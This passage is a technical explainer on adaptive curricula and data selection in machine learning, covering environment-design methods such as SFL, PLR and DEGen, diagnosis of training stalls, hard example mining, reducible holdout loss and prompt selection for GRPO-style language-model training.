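Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which needs no regret estimate. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the student in each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Calculate each level's success rate p, and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For the next 50 updates, train on a mixture in which half of the levels come from this set and half are new random ones.
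4. Start again with 5,000 new levels.

The product p(1 − p) combines the chance that a run shows the student how to succeed, p, with the student's room to improve, 1 − p. The extra runs take little time if the simulator can run thousands of levels at once on a graphics processor. In one maze test, they added 2.2 seconds to every 35 seconds of training. With a slow simulator, they could take up most of the budget.

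Earlier studies had usually tested students on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead measured robustness on each student's worst levels. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran the student ten times in each, and reported its success rate on the worst levels, such as the worst 1% or 10%. They measured this rate with new runs, because a level can rank among the worst by bad luck.

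Apart from an oracle that knew which levels were solvable, SFL did best on the worst levels in all four tests. The table shows how often students trained with each method solved the 10,000 levels, averaged over repeated training runs. PLR and ACCEL used MaxMC. Minigrid is a standard maze test.

| Method | One robot: solved under 10% of the time | One robot: solved at least 90% of the time | Four robots: at least 90% | Minigrid: at least 90% |
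|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 179 | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| PLR | 91 | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL | 85 | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| SFL | 28 | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |
| Oracle | 37 | 9,835 | not tested | not tested |

With four robots sharing a maze, PLR and ACCEL did worse than random selection. SFL led by a large margin, but it also ran for longer, because the researchers matched the number of updates rather than the computing time. On one type of graphics card, a run took 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL. The researchers did match computing time in the test with one robot. SFL's advantage in Minigrid was small because every method solved nearly all the levels.

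The oracle scored each solvable level by 1 − p, which is close to true regret in these mazes. It did about as well as SFL, so PLR and ACCEL seem to do worse because they estimate regret poorly, not because regret itself is a bad score. Swapping the scores also supports this explanation, since PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability and SFL got worse when it used PVL or MaxMC.

The exact scoring formula matters less than which levels it excludes. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than using p(1 − p), but still beat PLR and ACCEL. Moving the score's peak from p = 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 worked badly.

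Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic environments with two outcomes, success or failure, which rules out the coin toss. Its estimates of success rates are also noisy, so some levels get into the set by luck.

Measuring learning directly could avoid the coin toss problem. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the student's parameters. If one small training step changes the parameters by Δw = η∇J, where J is the expected return on the level and η is the step size, the return rises by about ∇J · Δw = ‖Δw‖²/η, which is proportional to the squared size of the change. On a coin toss, no choice affects the result, so the average gradient is zero. But an update based on a few runs would still contain some noise, which could make the coin toss look useful.

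### A test on legged robots

Most of this evidence comes from mazes and other simple simulations. Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 methods on five simulated four-legged robots, using eight terrain settings such as slope, stair height and gap width. They trained each robot five times with each method. The table shows success rates for two of the robots, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on kinds of terrain that were not in the training set:

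| Method | Go1: random | Go1: new kinds | Barkour: random | Barkour: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
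| Promotion by success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

Promotion by success is a simple rule that robot engineers already use. Each terrain comes in 11 versions, from flat to full difficulty, and 32 copies of the robot try one version together. They move up a step if at least half succeed, and down if they walk less than half the distance they should have. The rule needs neither a regret estimate nor a buffer. Across five robots and four kinds of test, it was among the best methods in 13 of 20 cases, and ACCEL was among the best in 11. Neither robust PLR with PVL nor random selection over the full range was among the best in any case.

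On random terrain, training only on easy levels did better than most of the adaptive methods. This is partly because the test terrain was at a quarter of full difficulty, which is closer to the easy training levels, at a tenth, than to most of the full range. Easy training did much less well on new kinds of terrain, where learnability gave the best result for Barkour. The results also suggest that the starting difficulty can matter as much as the score used to select levels. When a new student's success rate p is close to 0 on almost every level, there are few useful levels to select by learnability.

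These results only partly qualify the findings for SFL, because Gilewicz and colleagues used SFL's score inside PLR instead of the full SFL method. The best method also varied by robot. On Spot, the success rates of all 14 methods on random terrain were within 3.8 percentage points of each other, and versions of PAIRED performed best on the new terrain.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Even a teacher that measured regret exactly could choose badly. Suppose two levels look identical to the student, but the goal is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A policy made for either level alone would score 1, but the best the student can guarantee in both is 0.5, by picking a door at random. Its regret will stay at 0.5 however long it trains, so the teacher could keep choosing these levels after the student has nothing left to learn from them.

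Suppose there is also a maze where the student's regret is 0.3 and training could reduce it to zero. The teacher keeps choosing the door levels because their regret is higher, at 0.5, so the student never learns the maze. The game is still at an equilibrium, since no policy can bring the largest regret below 0.5. The guarantee that the student can solve every solvable level doesn't apply, because no single policy solves both door levels.

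Beukman, Coward and colleagues examined this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Rutherford and colleagues summarise the work as showing that even true regret doesn't always correspond to learnability, and that training can stagnate as a result. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues call this regret stagnation in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), and describe it as the teacher continuing to sample high-regret levels after the student has stopped improving on them.

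Learnability doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the student picks a door at random, both levels have p = 0.5 and get the highest possible score. If it always goes left, p is 1 in one level and 0 in the other, and both score zero.

### Rare hard levels in large environments

Methods that draw levels at random also work poorly when difficulty depends on a rare combination of features. Mead and colleagues studied mazes containing a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key. Only a few require a new skill, because the door blocks the only path to the goal. If one random maze in 1,000 is like this, a sample of 5,000 contains about five, and each has a learnability of 0 until the student first solves it.

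Mead and colleagues argue that PVL is a poor guide to such levels because it rewards runs that went better than expected, while hard levels usually go worse than expected. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for the opposite. In its simplest form, it compares the most promising point of a run with the result:

estimated regret = max over steps (reward so far + predicted future return) − actual return

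Suppose the predicted return is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.8 when the student picks up the key, and falls to 0.1 when it takes a wrong turn, and the run then fails and returns 0. The estimated regret is 0.8, because the student once seemed to have a good chance of reaching the goal. PVL is 0 for the same run, because the result was worse than the prediction at every step. The full MNA score averages many such estimates from different starting points and over shorter stretches of the run.

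For a level with one decision, MNA averages (1 − p)V, apart from a constant factor, whereas PVL averages p(1 − V). Both equal learnability if V = p, but they respond to mistaken predictions in opposite ways:

| Level | Success rate p | Predicted return V | PVL | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hard, but looks easy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Unsolvable, but looks easy | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
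| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

MNA avoids the mastered level and finds the hard one, but it would choose the unsolvable level first. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. This also removes some useful hard levels that the student could occasionally solve but has failed in every run so far. The derivation of MNA assumes a deterministic environment, so the rule doesn't remove the coin toss.

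Their other proposal, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), helps a teacher network learn which of its choices made a level hard. A PAIRED teacher designs the whole level and then receives one score. In a maze of 21 by 21 squares, that score covers all 441 squares, including some the student never saw. DEGen generates each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it. The teacher's reward for a choice is the estimated regret over the student's steps between that choice and the next one. If the teacher places a locked door and the student's chances of success drop sharply in the next few steps, the teacher is rewarded almost immediately.

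In ordinary mazes, DEGen learned more slowly at first but finished about level with the replay methods. In mazes with keys, it did best, followed by PLR with MNA, while SFL and PLR with the older scores did poorly. DEGen's lead over PLR and ACCEL, both using MNA, grew as the training mazes increased from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Every method received the same number of student updates in these comparisons, but DEGen took about four times as long as PLR or ACCEL. With equal computing time, its advantage would be smaller and might disappear in small mazes.

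SFL's poor result doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier success, because the tests were different. Mead and colleagues used hand-designed mazes that all required the key. If only one random maze in 1,000 requires it, a student that never learns to use the key would still solve 99.9% of a random test set, and in a set of 10,000 it would fail only ten of the worst 100 levels. Measuring performance on the worst random levels is less arbitrary than choosing a few levels by hand, but the result still depends on what the random generator tends to produce.

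DEGen also requires developers to know which parameters affect what the student is about to see. This is simple in a grid maze but much harder in a realistic driving simulator.

### Students that stop learning

Training can also stall because of the student's learning algorithm. Two 2026 studies examined this in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics tasks.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, started with SFL, the best method on Kinetix at the time. With its usual 2,048 parallel environments, the student stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse. The researchers traced this to PPO, the algorithm that updates the student in most of this work. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of runs and updates the policy. If each update is too large for the amount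 of data behind it, the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it.

The same thing happens in a much simpler problem. Suppose a program minimises x² by repeating x ← x − η(2x + noise), where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. x ends up scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 when the step size η is 0.1 and 0.05 when η is 0.01. Averaging over 100 times as much data reduces the noise, which cuts the scatter to a tenth.

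Running more environments in parallel gives PPO more data for each update and makes it change the policy less for a given amount of data. With the same selection rule and more than a million environments on 128 graphics processors, the student kept improving up to a trillion steps. The larger runs also searched more random levels for learnable ones, but that alone didn't prevent the stall. A developer who saw only the original learning curve might have wrongly blamed the teacher for the stall.

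Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined the student network during training with PLR. On the most complex tasks, its parameters grew, its internal representations became more alike, and its predictions became worse at ranking good and bad outcomes. Poor predictions matter more with an adaptive teacher such as PLR, which uses them to score levels. PLR kept giving high scores to complex levels even though the student rarely solved them and their learnability was low.

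The researchers then changed the part of the network that predicts returns. They capped the size of its parameters and had it predict probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number. With the selection rule and number of training steps unchanged, the modified students did better under PLR, SFL and ACCEL. When the researchers extended PLR training on the simplest tasks from two to five billion steps, the original student's return fell, while the modified student's kept rising.

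The changes also helped students that trained on random levels, where the teacher never reacts to the student. A shifting curriculum therefore can't be the only cause of the damage, though it may worsen the damage. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say they haven't established which change inside the network causes the poor performance.

Their results seem to differ from those of Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, since they found little further gain from increasing the number of parallel environments from 2,048 to 4,096. But they tested this on the simplest tasks with a fixed total number of steps. Large batches matter more in long training runs, where a student with small batches has time to plateau.

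### Recognising the failures in training curves

The success rate on the teacher's chosen levels is a poor measure of progress. If the teacher always picks levels with p near 0.5, this curve stays near 50% even while the student improves quickly. Developers therefore also need a curve for a fixed set of random levels that the teacher never uses for training. Comparing the two curves can help to identify what has gone wrong:

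| Problem | Signs in the curves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable levels | Success on chosen levels stays near 0, and success on the fixed set stops rising | Look for a solution to some chosen levels by hand or with another program |
| Mastered levels | Success on chosen levels is near 100% and their learnability is near 0 | Compare them with a random sample |
| Results that depend on chance | The same levels stay near 50% and keep high learnability scores | Repeat the same actions with different random seeds |
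| Regret that can't fall | Estimated regret levels off above 0, and success on the fixed set stops rising | Train on other levels for a while and see whether the fixed-set curve rises |
| Updates too large for the data | Success is flat or falling, but each update still changes the policy a lot | Resume from a saved copy with smaller steps or more runs per update |
| Damage inside the student | Parameters grow, predictions rank outcomes less well, and success levels off or falls | Limit parameter growth and train again with the same selection rule |
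| Forgetting | Success on one type of level drops after the teacher moves to another | Keep a separate test curve for each type |

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues tested whether large policy updates had caused a student to stall on a simulated walking task. When they resumed training with smaller updates, the student began to improve immediately and reached the same level as one trained with small updates throughout. When they went back to larger updates, performance fell to the old plateau.

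Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed forgetting when they trained students on simple tasks, then on more complex ones, then on simple ones again. After the return to simple tasks, the original student lost much of its gain on the complex tasks despite keeping its buffer of old levels, while the modified student lost less.

Averaging several training runs into one curve can hide failed runs. Gilewicz and colleagues found that some runs on the Go2 robot never learned to walk, while others using the same method did. The averaged curve looks like that of a student that learns slowly, so developers should plot each run separately before they change the teacher.

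## Choosing training examples and prompts by difficulty

A teacher in a simulator can generate new levels, but developers who train a classifier or a language model usually start with a fixed collection of examples or prompts and have to decide which ones to train on next. A large collection contains many examples the network already handles and some it can't learn from, such as mislabeled pictures.

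### Hard example mining

Hard example mining trains a network on the examples with the highest loss. For a classifier, the loss on a picture x with label y is −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives the label. The loss is 0.05 if that probability is 95%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, applied the idea to networks that find and name the objects in a picture. Datasets for this task contain far more easy examples than hard ones. Selecting the hard ones automatically during training improved accuracy on standard benchmarks, especially on larger and more difficult datasets.

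The method depends on correct labels. If a picture of a pedestrian is labelled "road sign", a good classifier will predict "pedestrian", so the picture's loss stays high. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) describes experiments with random errors in 10% of the labels of three image datasets. The pictures with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and training on them gave much worse results than training on random pictures. For example, if a developer draws 320 pictures, 32 of them mislabelled, and trains on the 32 with the highest loss, most of the pictures in that training batch may have wrong labels.

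Developers who worry about label errors often train on examples with a small loss instead of a large one, as *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains. This avoids many wrong labels but neglects correctly labelled examples that are hard for the network. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found that difficulty and label errors both raise the loss and lower the network's confidence. A developer therefore can't separate hard examples from mislabelled ones by loss alone.

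### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed comparing two losses. They set aside part of the data, called the holdout set, and trained a small model on it. The score of an example is:

reducible holdout loss = L(y | x; D_t) − L(y | x; D_ho)

L(y | x; D_t) is the loss of the network in training, which has learned from the data D_t so far. L(y | x; D_ho) is the loss of the small model, which has learned only from the holdout set D_ho. If other correctly labelled data doesn't help a model to predict a label, more training probably won't help either. The table shows four invented pictures:

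| Picture | Network's probability for the label | Small model's probability | Network's loss | Small model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Mislabelled | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Very unusual | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 2.81 | 0.18 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 1.95 |

Hard example mining would choose the mislabelled picture, while the reducible loss is highest for the hard but learnable one.

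The formula is derived from the goal of choosing the example that would most reduce the loss on the holdout set if the network trained on it. Bayes' rule turns this goal into a difference between two losses, but computing the second loss exactly requires a model trained on both D_t and D_ho and updated after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead used a small model trained once on D_ho.

They tested the method on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, many with wrong labels. Networks trained this way reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than with uniform sampling, and their final accuracy was 2% higher. The researchers reused the same small model, which was only 62% accurate, for all the networks in this comparison.

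The figure of 18 counts training steps, not total computation. The network must also process every candidate to score it, which takes up to a third as much computation as training on it. If a developer scores ten candidates for each one selected, a step takes up to 4.3 times the usual computation, and the saving falls to about fourfold, before counting the small model's computation. Developers can spread the scoring over extra machines, so the saving in time may be larger.

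The method also gives a low score to unusual pictures, because the holdout set contains few similar ones. This suits developers who want good average accuracy. But if pictures of pedestrians in dense fog are rare in the data, the method may give them low scores too, even though mistakes on such pictures are dangerous.

### Groups of answers that give no signal

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming by having the model answer a prompt several times and letting a program check the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, then compares the answers to the same prompt. Each answer i gets an advantage:

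A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, r̄ is 0.125 and s is 0.354, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.47 and each wrong one has −0.35. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, although its answers took as long to generate as any others.

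We can calculate how often this happens from the model's success rate p. If the G answers in a group are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a useful group is:

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With two answers per prompt, this equals 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability score that some teachers use to choose levels. With more answers, the curve is flatter in the middle:

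| Success rate | Chance of a useful group, G = 8 | Chance of a useful group, G = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.832 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.570 | 0.966 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.337 | 0.806 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.077 | 0.275 |

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages in a useful group always add up to G − 1, whether one answer is correct or half of them are. By this measure, difficulty affects how often a prompt gives a signal, but not the signal's strength. A developer who samples eight answers per prompt therefore gains little by moving from prompts with success rates of 0.3 to prompts at 0.5, but a lot by avoiding those near 0 and 1.

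### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest remedy is to generate the answers first and discard the useless groups. The training method DAPO does this, and keeps trying new prompts until it has enough useful groups for an update. It doesn't have to predict difficulty, but it wastes the computation spent on discarded answers. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that such filtering greatly increases the number of answers a model has to generate. When Sha and colleagues ran DAPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, 3,325 of the 8,256 answers it generated per training run belonged to useless groups.

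### Sampling around even odds

Other methods estimate p from past answers and pick prompts whose estimate is close to 0.5 before generating any new answers. But p changes as the model learns. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* that even a predictor that is exactly right about the current model can rank tasks wrongly after the next update. Their bound on the prediction error includes a term that grows with the size of the update.

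*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Existing estimates of difficulty were wrong by more than 0.25 (two answers in eight) on average, while two fresh measurements of the same model differed by about 0.17. The errors began to grow after about 40 training steps.

DARE corrects old results with importance sampling, which gives more weight to stored answers that the current model is more likely to produce than the earlier version that wrote them. If a prompt has two correct stored answers weighted 1.5 each and two wrong ones weighted 0.5 each, the estimated failure rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

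Zhou and colleagues also tested selection alone, using several ways to estimate difficulty and always choosing prompts with an estimated difficulty of 0.5. With most of these estimates, the model learned in fewer steps and less time than with random selection, but final accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The complete DARE method improved accuracy more, scoring 72.6% on a mathematics test compared with 67.4% for ordinary GRPO. However, it also generates 16 answers for hard prompts, gives the model hints from its earlier successes and adjusts rewards for length, so selection explains only part of the gain. The paper reports a larger gain for a 7-billion-parameter model, but three of the four baseline scores match those of the smaller model, so that result needs checking.

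Kim and colleagues avoid separate estimates by using a quantity that their training method already computes. They report improvements of up to 29.1% over GRPO on competition mathematics, but they also changed the training objective and reused old answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing prompts near 0.5.

### Predicting difficulty before training

Estimates based on past answers are no use at the start, when the model hasn't answered anything. ThinkPrior fills this gap with a smaller model:

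1. The smaller model answers every prompt 16 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. ThinkPrior treats the result as if the model in training had answered about four times with the same success rate. This is a deliberately weak starting estimate, because the two models differ.
3. It calculates the expected chance of a useful group for each prompt, averaged over the uncertainty in p, and selects the prompts with the highest values.
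4. After each group of answers, it adds the numbers of correct and wrong ones to the prompt's estimate.

Averaging over the uncertainty in p matters because an estimate of 0.5 may reflect a lack of data about the prompt. A group of eight is useful 99.2% of the time if p is known to be 0.5, but 77.8% of the time if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 60 steps on 250 problems. In the first ten steps, 13.8% of groups were useless with ThinkPrior, versus 37.9% with uniform sampling. Both methods generated 64 answers per step, or 3,840 in total, but ThinkPrior also needed 4,000 answers from the smaller model. Developers can reuse those 4,000 answers in later runs on the same prompts.

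Combining ThinkPrior with DAPO cut the number of answers by 10.6%, or 875 per run, without changing accuracy. If the compute needed per answer is proportional to model size, the 4,000 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model take as much compute as about 1,700 from the larger one, and the savings make up for this after about two runs.

Difficulty estimates from the smaller model are also sometimes wrong. The smaller model always solved or always failed 21 of the 76 prompts that were most useful for the larger model, which put them near the bottom of the initial ranking. Sixteen answers per prompt is a small sample for labeling difficulty reliably.

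### Spending more answers on hard prompts

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that many prompts seem impossible only because the model has had too few attempts. In the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of a set of prompts with one attempt each, but 81.3% with 256. DAPO would usually discard the hardest of these prompts, so the model would rarely learn from them.

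One version of Reinforce-Ada estimates each prompt's success rate, p, and generates answers in proportion to 1/√p. A prompt with a success rate of 0.04 therefore gets five times as many answers as one the model always solves, within set limits. Another version keeps generating until it has enough correct and wrong answers, up to 32 in the main experiments, and then trains on four of them. On average, it takes 1/p attempts to get the first correct answer, so hard prompts automatically get more attempts. As the model improves, wrong answers become rare, and this version has to generate more answers to find them.

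### Gains at equal cost

The table compares the methods with uniform sampling. The first three rows give accuracy on a test of 500 mathematics problems, and the last two give an average over four sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model size | Uniform | Adaptive | Was the cost equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, run by Sha and colleagues | 7 billion | 54.5% | 60.5% | No: about 138 answers per step against 64 |
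| Selection near 0.5, six kinds of estimate | 1.5 billion | 67.4% | 67.9–69.8% | Unclear: comparison by steps and time |
| ThinkPrior | 7 billion | 54.5% | 56.1% | Partly: 64 answers per step each, plus the smaller model's 4,000 |
| Reinforce-Ada, estimated success rates | 1.5 billion | 46.1% | 46.5% | Roughly |
| Reinforce-Ada, sampling until balanced | 1.5 billion | 45.3% | 47.6% | No: 2.8 times as long per step |

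The largest gain came from a method that generated more than twice as many answers. With roughly equal compute, Reinforce-Ada gained 0.4 points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. ThinkPrior's gain is also uncertain. In a larger comparison with 16 runs per method, removing only the smaller model's estimates changed accuracy by 0.7 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.5).

There is better evidence that adaptive selection saves computation. The balanced version of Reinforce-Ada did about as well with about eight to ten answers per prompt (47.6%) as uniform sampling did with 16 (47.3%). The paper's abstract describes the inference budget as unchanged, but training steps took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long as with the basic version of GRPO. A fair comparison for any of these methods is therefore a uniform run with the same total computing time, including the time spent on estimates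 and discarded answers.

### Arguments for keeping very easy and very hard prompts

Zhou and colleagues have DARE keep some probability of selecting easy prompts, partly because a model that never sees them might forget how to solve them, but their results provide little evidence of forgetting. On the easiest problems, models trained only on prompts with estimated failure rates near 0.5 scored between 87.4% and 91.2%, compared with 88.4% for random selection. DARE's default settings also make easy prompts very rare, since a prompt with an estimated failure rate of 0.3 is about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one at 0.5. Forgetting may matter more in longer training or when the type of task changes, as Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed in simulated physics tasks. Regularly testing the model on a fixed set of easy prompts would help detect it and takes little compute.

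There is stronger evidence that training can suppress rare correct answers, even on prompts of medium difficulty. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 45% of its answers and by a rare method in 5%. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of N answers is useful but doesn't include the rare method:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

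Here μ is the total success rate, 0.5, and τ is the probability of the rare method, 0.05. The probability that a group gives a training signal but doesn't include the rare method is 45% for two answers, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. Training on such a group makes the common method more likely, partly by making the rare one less likely. Very small groups do less damage because they often give no signal, and large groups do less because they usually include the rare method.

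Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct. It was 70.5% before training, and 75.0% after training with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Training with groups of eight therefore lowered pass@256, although it raised accuracy with a single attempt from 10.9% to 37.3%.

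Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X is the number of correct answers, N is the group size and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one correct answer gets 0.94. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%, without requiring extra answers. Because F-GRPO reduces the influence of easy prompts, these results support emphasizing rare successes on hard prompts, but they don't support keeping easy prompts.

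### Retraining on failures that testing has found

If testers find that a driving policy hits pedestrians in dense fog, its developers can train it on those scenes. But the policy may learn to handle only those scenes, without fixing the weakness that caused the collisions.

Evidence is mixed on whether such repairs help beyond the failures they target. Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on DeepXplore's inputs raised accuracy by up to 3%, which suggests some general benefit. But in Weiss and Tonella's experiment on clothing pictures, retraining on random pictures gave most of the improvement that retraining on likely failures did. Repairs also seem to carry over poorly between different kinds of failure, such as those found by DeepHunter and by gradient-based searches. The policy for one of Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoids passed every old test but still failed elsewhere.

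Retesting a network on the failures used to retrain it can't show whether the repair worked. A network with millions of parameters can learn the right response to a few hundred scenes without learning a rule that covers similar ones. Chance can also make a useless repair look successful, since a scene that fails in only 10% of runs will usually pass the next run without any repair.

A better test uses scenes that played no part in the training. Before retraining, testers can group the collisions by cause and hold out some whole groups, because a search often returns many near-copies of one collision, and a near-copy of a training scene is hardly a new test. They also need new scenes from the same foggy conditions, drawn at random instead of by a search for failures. Suppose the policy failed in half of such scenes before retraining and in 20 out of 400 new ones afterwards. Its failure rate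 in these conditions would then be between about 3% and 8%, with 95% confidence, so the repair would extend well beyond the original scenes.

To see how much of the improvement came from training on the failures, developers can give a second copy of the policy the same amount of extra training on random scenes. They also need to test the retrained policy on fresh scenes from the deployment distribution, because a policy that learns to brake earlier in fog may start braking without cause in clear weather. If they retrain on any failures from these tests, they need another set of unused scenes to test the next version.
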